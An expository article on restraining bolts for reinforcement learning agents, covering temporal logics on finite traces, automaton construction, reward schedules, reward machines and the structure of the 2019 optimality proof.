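# Restraining bolts for reinforcement learning agents: the formalism, the optimality theorem and its assumptions

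## Background: decision processes, temporal formulas and automata

In reinforcement learning, a restraining bolt is a separate component that gives a learning agent extra reward when a sequence of events satisfies a rule. The rule is a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens in what order, and its truth depends on features of the world that the agent does not observe. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes the name from Star Wars, where owners fit droids with a similar device to limit what the droids can do. One of the paper's examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. From its own rewards alone, the robot learns only to bring an item to somebody by a short route. The bolt adds the requirements that everyone get exactly one drink and one snack and that no minor get alcohol.

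Along with the extra reward, the bolt sends the agent a running summary of how far the formula has progressed. According to the main theorem of the 2019 paper, the agent can learn to act optimally from its own observations and this summary alone. Whether that is true depends on how the world changes and what rewards it gives, and the conditions are hard to state without some older theory about decision processes, temporal logic and automata.

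### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $Tr$ and a reward function $R$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $Tr(s,a,s')$, and the agent receives the numerical reward $R(s,a,s')$. The process is called "Markov" because neither function depends on how the agent reached $s$.

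A policy $\rho$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may consult the whole history, or it may be a reactive policy, which chooses from the current observation alone. The discounted value $v^\rho(s)$ is the expected sum of all rewards from $s$ onwards when the agent follows $\rho$, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For a reactive policy in a Markov decision process, this long sum has a short description in terms of itself:

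$$v^\rho(s)=\sum_{s'}Tr(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v^\rho(s')\bigr],\qquad a=\rho(s).$$

Suppose the party robot stands in front of a guest. Each attempt to hand over a glass succeeds with probability 0.8. Success earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while failure changes nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Bellman equation for the value $v$ of this state is $v=0.8+0.2\times0.9\times v$, so $v$ is about 0.976. With more states, there is one such equation for each, and together they form a linear system.

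A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value at any state. With discounted rewards, some deterministic reactive policy is always optimal, so an agent that sees the full state gains nothing from remembering the past. One can read such a policy off the optimal action values. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and it satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

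$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}Tr(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_b Q^*(s',b)\bigr].$$

In each state, the action with the highest $Q^*$ is an optimal choice.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

A reinforcement learner is given the states and actions but not $Tr$ or $R$, and has to find a good policy from experience. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the entry for $(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the target $r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$. Sarsa uses the target $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ instead, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning therefore estimates $Q^*$ however the agent explores, whereas Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory moves.

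*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives conditions under which Q-learning's table of estimates converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. The process must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and rewards of finite variance. The table needs a separate entry for every state-action pair, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the fractions $\alpha$ must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as they do when $\alpha$ is $1/n$ at the $n$th visit.

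The core of the proof is short, and it is where the Markov property comes in. Average the Q-learning target over everything that could happen after $(s,a)$, then subtract the Bellman equation for $Q^*(s,a)$. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}Tr(s,a,s')\,\bigl[\max_b Q(s',b)-\max_b Q^*(s',b)\bigr],$$

and the size of this is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error anywhere in the table. On average, then, each update aims at a number closer to the truth than the worst current entry, and the shrinking fractions average out the noise. The cancellation works only if the same $Tr$ and $R$ govern every visit to $s$. If two histories that end in $s$ lead to different futures, the average target depends on which history the agent has just lived through, and the argument no longer applies.

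There is little doubt that the convergence theorem is correct. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) presents what it describes as the first machine-checked proof, in the Lean 4 proof assistant, that Q-learning converges almost surely when the data come from a Markov chain rather than independent draws. In any application, it remains an open question whether the process the agent faces meets the theorem's conditions.

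Sarsa learns the value of what the agent does, so it also requires the agent to explore forever while becoming greedy in the limit, which means that the probability of choosing the action with the highest current estimate tends to 1. Singh and colleagues show that it is enough to explore at random with probability $c/n$ at the $n$th visit to a state, for some $c$ between 0 and 1. They also illustrate the effect of persistent exploration with a three-state example. With $\gamma=0.9$, the better action in one state has value 75.8 and the other has value 74.9. If the agent takes exploratory actions half of the time, the order reverses and the values become 58.6 and 58.8. This happens because the first action leads to a state where a random move sharply lowers the return. Their theorems cover one-step updates with lookup tables, but not multi-step versions of Sarsa or neural networks.

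In a partially observable Markov decision process, the state still has Markov dynamics, but at each step the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on that state. Different states can produce the same observation, so the observation may predict the future less well than the state does, and the best policy may depend on earlier observations as well as the current one.

### Rewards that depend on history

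The rule "reward the robot if the snack came after the drink" is non-Markovian when the robot's state records only where it is and what it has just delivered. A history in which the robot delivers a drink and then a snack ends with the same state and action as one in which it delivers two snacks, but only the first should be rewarded. No function $R(s,a,s')$ can distinguish the two. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives a similar example, in which an agent is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it, and the state records only current requests and deliveries.

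The best action can depend on history too. A robot that holds nothing and stands between the bar and the kitchen should fetch a drink if it has not yet served one, and a snack if it has. A reactive policy over these states cannot distinguish the two situations.

In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, gave the general model, the non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. It keeps the states, actions and Markovian transitions of an ordinary decision process and changes only the reward, which becomes a function $\bar R$ of the whole history so far. The value of a trace, a sequence of states and actions, is

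$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,i-1}\,\bar R(\text{first } i \text{ steps}),$$

and a policy maps histories to actions.

$\bar R$ can't be written out as a list because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues instead specify it with a finite set of pairs $(\varphi_i,r_i)$, where $\varphi_i$ is a temporal formula and $r_i$ is a number. After every step, the agent receives $r_i$ for each formula $\varphi_i$ that the history so far satisfies. The reward thus depends on partial traces, and one formula can yield reward many times in a single run.

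Designers had previously handled such rewards by adding variables to the state by hand, for example a flag for "drink already served". Bacchus and colleagues observe that finding a good set of variables generally takes considerable cleverness, particularly if the enlarged state space is to stay small. Their algorithm constructs the additions to the state from the formulas and so turns an NMRDP into an equivalent Markov decision process. The proof of the bolt theorem also relies on this reduction.

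### Formulas over finite traces

Bacchus and colleagues chose a backward-looking logic, reasoning that rewards should depend on what has already happened. De Giacomo and colleagues use two forward-looking logics and evaluate them on the trace so far. The basic statements of both logics are fluents, which are true-or-false properties of the world. In the bolt setting, the bolt can evaluate these properties but the agent cannot see them. A fluent configuration, written $l$, gives the truth values of all fluents at one moment. Formulas are evaluated on traces, which here are finite, nonempty sequences of fluent configurations.

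The simpler of the two languages is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. Its formulas combine fluents with "not", "and" and two temporal operators:

- $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next") is true at a step if another step follows and $\varphi$ is true there.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathcal U\,\varphi_2$ ("until") is true at a step if $\varphi_2$ is true there or at some later step, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step from the present one up to, but not including, that step.

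A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. The other common operators are abbreviations. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, is $\mathit{true}\,\mathcal U\,\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$, is $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. The formula $\mathit{Last}$ stands for $\neg\bigcirc\mathit{true}$, which means "no step follows", so it is true only at the final step of a trace.

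With $d$ for "the robot delivers a drink" and $n$ for "the robot delivers a snack", the rule about the snack becomes

$$\Diamond\bigl(d\wedge\bigcirc\Diamond(n\wedge \mathit{Last})\bigr).$$

A partial trace satisfies this formula if its final step is a snack delivery and some earlier step was a drink delivery. If a reward is attached to the formula, the agent receives it for every snack delivered after the first drink.

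Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. Over infinite traces, $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that over finite traces it means only that $\varphi$ is true at the last step. The formula $\Diamond\Box\varphi$ also reduces to this. In addition, $\neg\bigcirc\varphi$ and $\bigcirc\neg\varphi$ are not equivalent at the last step. Because no next step exists there, $\neg\bigcirc\varphi$ is true and $\bigcirc\neg\varphi$ is false.

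De Giacomo and Vardi introduced the second language, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), in the same 2013 paper. It adds regular expressions that describe stretches of a trace. A path expression $\varrho$ may be a condition on a single step, a test of another formula, a choice $\varrho_1+\varrho_2$, a sequence $\varrho_1;\varrho_2$ or a repetition $\varrho^*$. The formula $\langle\varrho\rangle\varphi$ is true at a step if some stretch that starts there matches $\varrho$ and ends at a step where $\varphi$ is true. The formula $[\varrho]\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at the end of every such matching stretch. The LTLf operators are special cases. For example, $\bigcirc\varphi$ is $\langle\mathit{true}\rangle\varphi$, and $\Diamond\varphi$ is $\langle\mathit{true}^*\rangle\varphi$.

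Roughly, LDLf adds to LTLf the ability to count in cycles. The formula $\langle\mathit{true};(\mathit{true};\mathit{true})^*\rangle\mathit{Last}$ is true of a trace exactly when the trace has an even number of steps, since it takes an odd number of moves to get from the first step to the last. No LTLf formula expresses this. LTLf has exactly the power of first-order logic over finite traces, which can quantify over positions in the trace, and of the star-free regular expressions, which use complement in place of unrestricted repetition. LDLf has exactly the power of monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of positions, and of all regular expressions and finite automata. Despite LDLf's greater power, De Giacomo and Vardi found that deciding whether any trace satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete for both languages.

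### From a formula to an automaton

To give rewards during a run, the bolt must check after each step whether the trace so far satisfies the formula. It can do this without rereading the trace, because every LTLf or LDLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton has a finite set $Q$ of states, a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. At each step it reads the current fluent configuration $l$ and moves from its state $q$ to $\delta(q,l)$. The trace so far satisfies the formula if and only if the automaton's current state is in $F$.

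The automaton can be very large. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, construct it in two stages. The first yields a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves at once. Its states are sets of subformulas that the rest of the trace must make true, so $n$ subformulas give up to $2^n$ states. The second stage removes the nondeterminism by taking sets of those states as new states, up to $2^{2^n}$ of them. For $n=5$ the two bounds are 32 and about 4.3 billion. This doubly exponential size is a worst case, and many useful formulas stay far below it. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* reports that backward-looking versions of the two languages give an exponential improvement in computing the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues see the worst case as a reason to generate the automaton mechanically, because they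 consider it virtually impossible to devise its states by hand outside very simple cases.

One small example shows how such an automaton works. Let $g$ be a single fluent, say "the robot is at the bar", and take the formula

$$(\neg g)\;\mathcal U\;(g\wedge \mathit{Last}).$$

$g\wedge\mathit{Last}$ can be true only at the final step of a trace, and "until" requires $g$ to be false at every earlier step. So when the formula is evaluated after each step of a run, it is true exactly when $g$ is true for the first time.

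Its automaton can be derived by working out, after each step, how the trace must continue to satisfy the formula. As long as $g$ has been false at every step, the original requirement is unchanged, so the automaton stays in its start state $q_0$. When $g$ first becomes true, the trace satisfies the formula if it ends there, so the automaton enters the accepting state $q_1$. If another step follows, $g$ was true before the last step, which violates the formula however the trace continues. The automaton then moves to a sink $q_2$, a rejecting state that it never leaves.

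| Automaton state | Next state if $g$ is false | Next state if $g$ is true | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | no |
| $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | yes |
| $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | no |

In a trace where $g$ is false, false and then true, the automaton starts in $q_0$ and moves to $q_0$, $q_0$ and $q_1$. If a reward $r$ is attached to the formula, the agent receives it only at the third step, which adds $\gamma^2 r$ to the value of the trace. In a second trace, $g$ is true, false and then true, and the automaton moves to $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_2$. The agent receives the reward only at the first step, although $g$ is true again at the third.

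With the simpler formula $\Diamond g$, the agent would receive the reward at every step from the moment $g$ first becomes true, because every longer trace also satisfies $\Diamond g$. In a run that never ends, with $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted reward from that moment is $10r$, compared with $r$ for the formula with $\mathit{Last}$. Bacchus and colleagues describe the same two options in their backward-looking logic: rewarding only the first state that reaches a goal, or also rewarding every state after it.

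If the three-state automaton is in $q_0$ after reading at least one step, $g$ has been false at every step so far, including the current one. If it is in $q_1$, $g$ is true now. If it is in $q_2$, $g$ was true at some earlier step and may be true or false now.

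## The agent, the bolt and what passes between them

An automaton that tracks a formula about $g$ needs the truth value of $g$ at every step. In the restraining bolt setting, the agent cannot provide this value because it has no sensor for $g$. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore put the automaton in a separate component with its own sensors, and specify what that component sends to the agent.

### Two views of one world

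Let $W$ be the set of possible world states. A feature is a function $f_j:W\to D_j$ that gives each world state a value, such as a number, a category or a truth value. The robot's distance from the bar and the age of the guest in front of the robot are both features. The agent's sensors extract some features of the current world state $w$, and their values form the agent state $s$. The bolt's sensors extract other, true-or-false features, whose values form the fluent configuration $l$. A sequence of world states thus produces a sequence of agent states and a sequence of fluent configurations. For simplicity, the 2019 paper assumes that the agent and the bolt have no features in common.

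The formal definitions of agent and bolt are

$$M_{ag}=\langle S,A,Tr_{ag},R_{ag}\rangle,\qquad RB=\langle L,\{(\varphi_i,r_i)\}_{i=1}^m\rangle.$$

The agent is a Markov decision process over its own states, and it does not know $Tr_{ag}$ or $R_{ag}$. The bolt consists of the set $L$ of fluent configurations ($2^k$ for $k$ fluents) and $m$ pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$, where $\varphi_i$ is an LTLf or LDLf formula and $r_i$ is a reward.

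The bolt has no transition function and no model of how the world changes or how the agent works. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the classical approach in knowledge representation would require some "glue" between the two vocabularies, a formal account of how the agent's features ($s$) bear on the bolt's ($l$). They omit it because both sets of sensors report on the same world, so any correlation between them shows up in the agent's experience.

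The party robot observes its own position and orientation and the locations of drinks, snacks and people. It can move around, grasp items and deliver them, and it receives a reward of its own for each completed delivery. It cannot recognise individuals, and its state contains no record of who has received what. The bolt's features are each person's identity and age, and the items that person has received. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could provide this information. If two guests swapped seats, the robot's state would not change, but the bolt would detect that a different person was sitting at each table.

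### One time step

Suppose that the agent is in state $s$ and the bolt's automata are in states $q=(q_1,\dots,q_m)$. One step of the combined system then runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action $a$ on the basis of $q$ and $s$.
2. The action takes the world from $w$ to $w'$.
3. The agent's sensors extract $s'$ from $w'$, and the agent receives its ordinary reward $R_{ag}(s,a,s')$.
4. The bolt's sensors extract $l'$ from $w'$, and the bolt moves each automaton from $q_i$ to $q_i'=\delta_i(q_i,l')$.
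5. The bolt adds up the rewards $r_i$ of all formulas whose automata are now in accepting states, and sends the agent this sum together with $q'$.

The agent's total reward for the step is

$$R_{ag}(s,a,s')+\sum_{i:\,q_i'\in F_i}r_i .$$

Suppose the robot hands a cola to a fifteen-year-old guest who has had nothing so far. The robot registers that it has completed a delivery at a certain table and collects its delivery reward. The bolt registers who the guest is, how old she is and what she received, and its automaton moves to a state in which this guest has had her drink. The robot receives a code for that state but no reward from the bolt yet, because the formula also requires the robot to deliver snacks and serve the other guests.

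The construction builds on *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018), in which the automaton reads the state that the agent is leaving. In the 2019 version, it reads the configuration that the agent's action has just produced, so a reward for serving a snack arrives with the action that serves it, not one action later.

The step also assumes, implicitly in the 2019 paper, that the agent's features and the bolt's fluents advance together, with one new $l$ for each new $s$. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi point this out in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. If a rule concerns only every second step, the formula must therefore track whether each step is odd or even. They propose a separate clock that selects which fluent configurations the formula is evaluated on.

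The bolt needs no access to the agent's features or learning algorithm, so the same bolt can work with agents that have different bodies and actions. It cannot block an action. Its designer does need to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are, to choose rewards $r_i$ large enough to affect what the agent learns. One agent can also work with many bolts. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, observe that the agent needs only one additional variable, such as an integer that encodes $q$, to accommodate any bolt. After training, the bolt has to stay connected because the learned policy takes $q$ as an input, but the bolt's rewards are no longer needed.

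### What the automaton state contains

The agent needs $q$ as well as the extra reward, because without $q$ it could not act differently at different stages of the formula. For example, a robot is always in the same agent state and has two actions, "deliver a drink" and "deliver a snack". The bolt gives a reward of 1 for every snack that comes after the first drink, and $\gamma=0.9$. A robot that receives $q$ can deliver one drink and then only snacks, for a discounted total of $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$. Without $q$, a deterministic reactive policy repeats one action forever and gets no reward. If the policy may choose at random, it does best by delivering a drink about 24% of the time, for an expected discounted total of about 5.2.

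Even if the agent stored all its past states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, which De Giacomo and colleagues grant is possible in principle, it would not have the fluents, because those states do not include them. A robot with a perfect record of every table it has served would still not know whether the person at the table was a minor.

The bolt uses the unique minimal automaton for each formula. Two fluent sequences lead to the same state in this automaton exactly when every possible continuation makes the formula true after both or after neither. The state therefore contains everything about past fluents that affects which future fluents will earn reward, and nothing else. With several formulas, $q$ is a tuple with one state for each. Brafman and colleagues prove that the combined automaton is also minimal, provided its states must show which formulas are currently true.

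Suppose the robot serves two guests, and the fluents indicate at each step only what it has just delivered, to whom, and whether that person is a minor. The automaton then has to track four possibilities for each guest (nothing yet, a drink only, a snack only, or both), which makes 16 combinations. It also has a failure state, which it enters if a guest gets a second drink or a second snack, or if a minor gets alcohol. With 17 states in total, a learner with a lookup table needs 17 times as many entries as before.

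The choice of fluents affects this count. If a fluent stayed true after a guest received a drink, it would already hold part of the record, so the automaton could be smaller and $q$ would contain less information for the robot.

De Giacomo and colleagues stress that $q$ does not reveal the fluent configuration. This is true in the sense that the bolt never sends $l$, and that many configurations usually correspond to the same automaton state. Ten fluents give 1,024 configurations, far more than 17 automaton states can distinguish. For example, when both guests have had everything, $q$ does not indicate their ages.

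Some information does get through. In the three-state automaton for "$g$ is true for the first time", the accepting state occurs only when $g$ is true. If the robot serves a beer to a guest who has had nothing to drink and the automaton jumps to its failure state, the robot learns something about that guest's age. But $q$ generally lacks the information that would help to predict the next fluents. It determines which configurations would bring reward at the next step, but not how likely they are.

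### The learning problem

A policy for the combined system may use everything the agent has received so far. In the formal definition, it maps finite sequences of automaton states and agent states to actions:

$$\bar\rho:(Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S)^*\to A .$$

The problem is to find a policy that maximises the expected value, from the initial state, of

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}\Bigl[R_{ag}(s_{k-1},a_k,s_k)+\sum_{i:\,q_{i,k}\in F_i}r_i\Bigr],$$

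where $q_{i,k}$ is the state of the $i$th automaton after step $k$.

This expectation makes sense only if there are probabilities for the fluents as well as the agent states. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that a joint process exists, in which the current pair $(s,l)$ and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair:

$$Tr^{rb}_{ag}:S\times L\times A\to \mathit{Prob}(S\times L).$$

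They consider the assumption quite loose. If the current fluents and agent state do not determine these probabilities, one can add fluents to $L$ until they do, including fluents that occur in no formula. Neither the agent nor the bolt needs to know the joint process.

The proposed solution is to compute the minimal automaton for each formula, then let the agent run an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning or Sarsa on the reduced product. The agent treats the pair $(q,s)$ as if it were the state of a Markov decision process, but never constructs this process.

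An agent that learns this way finds only reactive policies of the form $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S\to A$, but the problem also allows policies that use the whole history of pairs. The main theorem of the 2019 paper asserts that some reactive policy of this form is as good as any policy that uses the whole history.

### When the bolt pays

The bolt follows the rule of Bacchus and colleagues and gives the reward $r_i$ after every step at which the trace so far satisfies $\varphi_i$, rather than once when the task is completed. With $r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $g$ first true at step 3, "eventually $g$" earns a discounted total of $0.81/(1-0.9)=8.1$ in a run that never ends, compared with 0.81 for a single reward at that step.

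Under a prohibition, the agent receives rewards from the start. Every partial trace satisfies $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$ as long as the fluent $\mathit{bad}$ has never been true, so an agent that never violates the rule collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If it first violates the rule at step 4, it keeps the first three rewards, worth 2.71, and loses the remaining 7.29. It cannot regain them, because no extension of the trace can satisfy the formula once $\mathit{bad}$ has been true.

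A designer who wants a different schedule has to write a different formula. Brafman and colleagues list a dozen in LDLf, including one that gives a reward for as long as $g$ has been true without interruption. In an endless run, rewarding "eventually $g$" at every step, rather than once, simply scales up the bolt's reward. The scaling matters a good deal when the agent has to weigh the bolt's reward against rewards of its own, but not when the bolt's reward is the only one.

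Negative rewards work the same way. In the Mountain Car problem, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, the usual reward is $-1$ for every step before the car reaches the goal. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, express this by attaching a reward of $-1$ to the formula "not eventually $p$", where $p$ means that the car has reached the goal. With $\gamma=0.9$ and arrival at step 3, the total is $-1.9$, which is 10 less than the 8.1 from attaching a reward of $+1$ to "eventually $p$". Every trace satisfies exactly one of the two formulas, so in an endless run the totals always differ by 10, and the same policies are optimal under both rewards.

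When the bolt's rewards depend on whether a formula is true, the agent also goes for long stretches without any. The robot could serve three of four items correctly and still receive nothing from the bolt. The 2019 implementation therefore uses a form of reward shaping, which gives part of the reward early as the automaton advances. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) write in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* that true-or-false evaluation still dominates the literature and leads to sparse rewards in long tasks. They use a quantitative version of LTLf to generate denser rewards.

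### Episodes and the fluent Done

Many tasks come in episodes, such as single games. After each episode the system starts a new trace and evaluates the formulas afresh. For these tasks, De Giacomo and colleagues assume a special fluent, $\mathit{Done}$, which becomes true when the world reaches a final configuration where no action can change anything or produce new reward. A formula can then restrict payment to the end of the episode. For example,

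$$\varphi\wedge\Diamond(\mathit{Done}\wedge\mathit{Last})$$

pays only if the episode is over and its whole trace satisfies $\varphi$.

In their experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues also reset the episode when the automaton reaches a state in which the formula is true or a failure state from which no formula can become true, or when the agent has taken a fixed number of actions. Because of the first rule, the bolt gives a reward at most once per episode. The table below compares the discounted totals for $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

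| Payment rule | "Eventually $g$", with $g$ first true at step 3 | "Always not $\mathit{bad}$", never violated |
|---|---|---|
| Every satisfying step, run never ends | 8.1 | 10 |
| Every satisfying step, episode stops after step 10 | 4.61 | 6.51 |
| Only when $\mathit{Done}$ is true, at step 10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Episode ends when the trace first satisfies the formula | 0.81 | 1 |

The reward schedule changes the agent's incentives. If the reward comes only at $\mathit{Done}$, which occurs at a fixed step, the agent gains nothing from reaching $g$ early. If the episode instead ends as soon as the formula is true, "always not $\mathit{bad}$" is pointless on its own, because one harmless step satisfies it and ends the episode. This rule suits tasks that the agent has to complete, such as serving everyone, and any prohibition must be part of the formula for such a task.

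Ending the episode also cuts off the agent's own rewards. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 of its own reward at every step and can make $g$ true whenever it likes. If the run never ends, it should make $g$ true immediately, for a total of $2+10=12$. If reaching $g$ ends the episode, doing so at the first step yields only 1.2, while avoiding $g$ forever yields 2. The optimal agent would then never satisfy the formula, unless something else limited the length of the episode.

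Brafman and colleagues describe another way to reward complete traces only. They add a "stop" action that ends the run, and reward the agent for the formulas that are true at that point. The agent must then make as many formulas as possible true at the same time, since it gets nothing for satisfying them earlier. For example, one formula might be true when the latest delivery was a drink, and another when it was a snack. An agent rewarded throughout the run can earn both rewards by alternating drinks and snacks, but an agent rewarded only at the end can earn just one.

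### Optimal policies that break the rule

A policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards need not satisfy the bolt's formulas. An agent that can gain 12 of its own reward by making $\mathit{bad}$ true at the first step should do so, because the most it can earn by obeying $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$ forever is 10. Raising $r$ would change the decision. De Giacomo and colleagues say that choosing a suitable scaling factor is an important issue in reinforcement learning but outside the scope of their paper.

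The problem remains even when the agent has no rewards of its own. Suppose a quick route reaches $g$ at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a slow route always reaches $g$ at step 6. For "eventually $g$", the quick route has value $0.6\times10=6$ and the slow one $0.9^5\times10\approx5.9$. The optimal policy therefore takes the quick route and fails to satisfy the formula in 40% of runs, even though the slow route would satisfy it every time.

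The bolt's designer can choose any features and any formula over them, including formulas the agent cannot satisfy. De Giacomo and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee compliance during training or afterwards, and they contrast it with methods that enforce safety constraints. One could verify that an optimal policy satisfies the specification by model checking, an automated method for testing a system against a formula, but this would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's fluents. The construction otherwise needs no such link between the agent's vocabulary and the bolt's. Unlike its namesake in Star Wars, this restraining bolt changes the agent's rewards without restricting its actions.

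### Reward machines

The formalism closest to the bolt is the reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes what happens at each step as input and outputs a reward. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* credits the concept to work by Toro Icarte and colleagues from 2018 onwards. A reward machine can attach rewards to transitions as well as states, which makes it easy to express a reward that is given only once. For example, for the goal "reach $b$", De Giacomo and colleagues draw a two-state machine that outputs 1 when $b$ is first true and 0 at every later step.

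Despite this flexibility, reward machines cannot express more than the bolt's formulas can. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to translate any reward machine into a set of pairs $(\varphi_i,r_i)$. They first convert it into an equivalent machine that attaches rewards to states. For each state, they then write an LDLf formula that is true of exactly the traces leading there, and pair the formula with that state's reward.

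A reward machine differs from a restraining bolt in its input, which De Giacomo and colleagues define as the learner's own states and actions. The 2019 paper draws a similar contrast with a 2018 method by Toro Icarte and colleagues for teaching an agent several tasks specified in temporal logic. According to the paper, that method requires the learner to evaluate the formula directly, whereas the bolt evaluates it for the learner, so the learner and the bolt can be designed separately.

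The difference has a mathematical consequence. Suppose that the agent's state determines the truth value of every fluent, so that $l'=\lambda(s')$ for some labelling function $\lambda$. For a single automaton, the probability of moving from $(q,s)$ to $(q',s')$ under action $a$ is then

$$P(q',s'\mid q,s,a)=\begin{cases}Tr_{ag}(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,\lambda(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

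The right-hand side contains only $q$, $s$, $a$ and the next pair, so the reduced product is a Markov decision process. The reduction of Bacchus and colleagues and the convergence theorem for Q-learning therefore both apply directly. With a restraining bolt, no such function $\lambda$ exists in general. The next automaton state depends on $l'$, whose probability may depend on the current configuration $l$, and the agent receives neither $l$ nor $l'$. The 2019 theorem therefore needs a separate argument that $l$ can be left out.

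## The published proof, step by step

The argument for leaving out $l$ comes at the end of a chain of six results. De Giacomo and colleagues begin with an agent that sees every feature the formulas mention, a case older theorems cover. They then add the bolt and change the decision process three times, until only the automaton state and the agent state remain. The results are sound through Lemma 4, but Lemma 5 and Theorem 6 both depend on an independence property that the paper neither states as an assumption nor proves.

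The table lists the three processes. Here $q$ is the tuple of automaton states, and $\delta(q,l')$ is the tuple the automata move to when they read $l'$.

| Process | State | What a policy may use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M^n_{ag}$, an NMRDP | $(s,l)$ | all pairs $(q,s)$ so far | Lemma 4 |
| $M'_{ag}$, the full product | $(q,s,l)$ | the current pair $(q,s)$ | Lemma 5 |
| $M^q_{ag}$, the reduced product | $(q,s)$ | the current pair $(q,s)$ | Theorem 6 |

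### Theorem 1, Lemma 2 and Theorem 3: an agent that sees the fluents

Theorem 1, from Brafman and colleagues, concerns an NMRDP $M$ with states $S$, transition function $Tr$ and reward formulas about the agent's own states, so the automata read their truth values from each state $s$. The theorem pairs $M$ with a process $M'$ whose states have the form $(q,s)$. An action changes $s$ to $s'$ with the same probabilities as in $M$, and the automata move from $q$ to $q'=\delta(q,s')$. The reward for a step depends only on $q'$, so $M'$ is an ordinary Markov decision process.

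According to Theorem 1, $M$ and $M'$ are equivalent in a sense that Bacchus and colleagues defined in 1996. Their definition uses two functions. One, $\tau$, strips a pair down to the state it extends, so $\tau(q,s)=s$. The other, $\sigma$, gives each state its starting version, $\sigma(s)=(q_0,s)$, where $q_0$ is the tuple of start states. Equivalence then requires three things:

1. For every $s$, $\tau(\sigma(s))=s$.
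2. If $M$ can move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ under action $a$, then from any pair that extends $s_1$ there is exactly one pair extending $s_2$ that $M'$ reaches with the same probability.
3. Matching trajectories that begin in a starting version earn the same reward.

Condition 1 is immediate. Condition 2 holds because the automata are deterministic, so $q$ and $s_2$ determine $q'$. Condition 3 holds because an automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies its formula. Brafman and colleagues gave this proof for their timing of the automata. It also works for the 2019 paper's timing, except that the automata then never read the initial state.

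Lemma 2 relates policies for $M'$ to policies for $M$. Given a reactive policy $\rho'$ for $M'$, the matching policy for $M$ runs the automata over the history so far to find $q$, then takes the action $\rho'(q,s)$. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the two policies have the same value, so an optimal $\rho'$ yields an optimal policy for $M$. De Giacomo and colleagues also use the converse, that every policy for $M$ has an equivalent in $M'$. They need it because the bolt problem allows only certain policies, and a result about optimal policies alone might concern policies that are not allowed.

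In the opposite direction, a policy for $M$ that depends on the whole history becomes a policy for $M'$ that also depends on the whole history. The agent can still act optimally in $M'$ without memory, because in a Markov decision process where the agent sees the full state, some reactive policy is optimal. Lemma 5 will depend on the distinction between these two facts.

By Theorem 3, an agent that receives $q$, $s$ and the rewards can run Q-learning or Sarsa on $M'$ without knowing the transition probabilities or the formulas. Since $M'$ is a Markov decision process, the convergence theorem for Q-learning applies, provided its other conditions hold.

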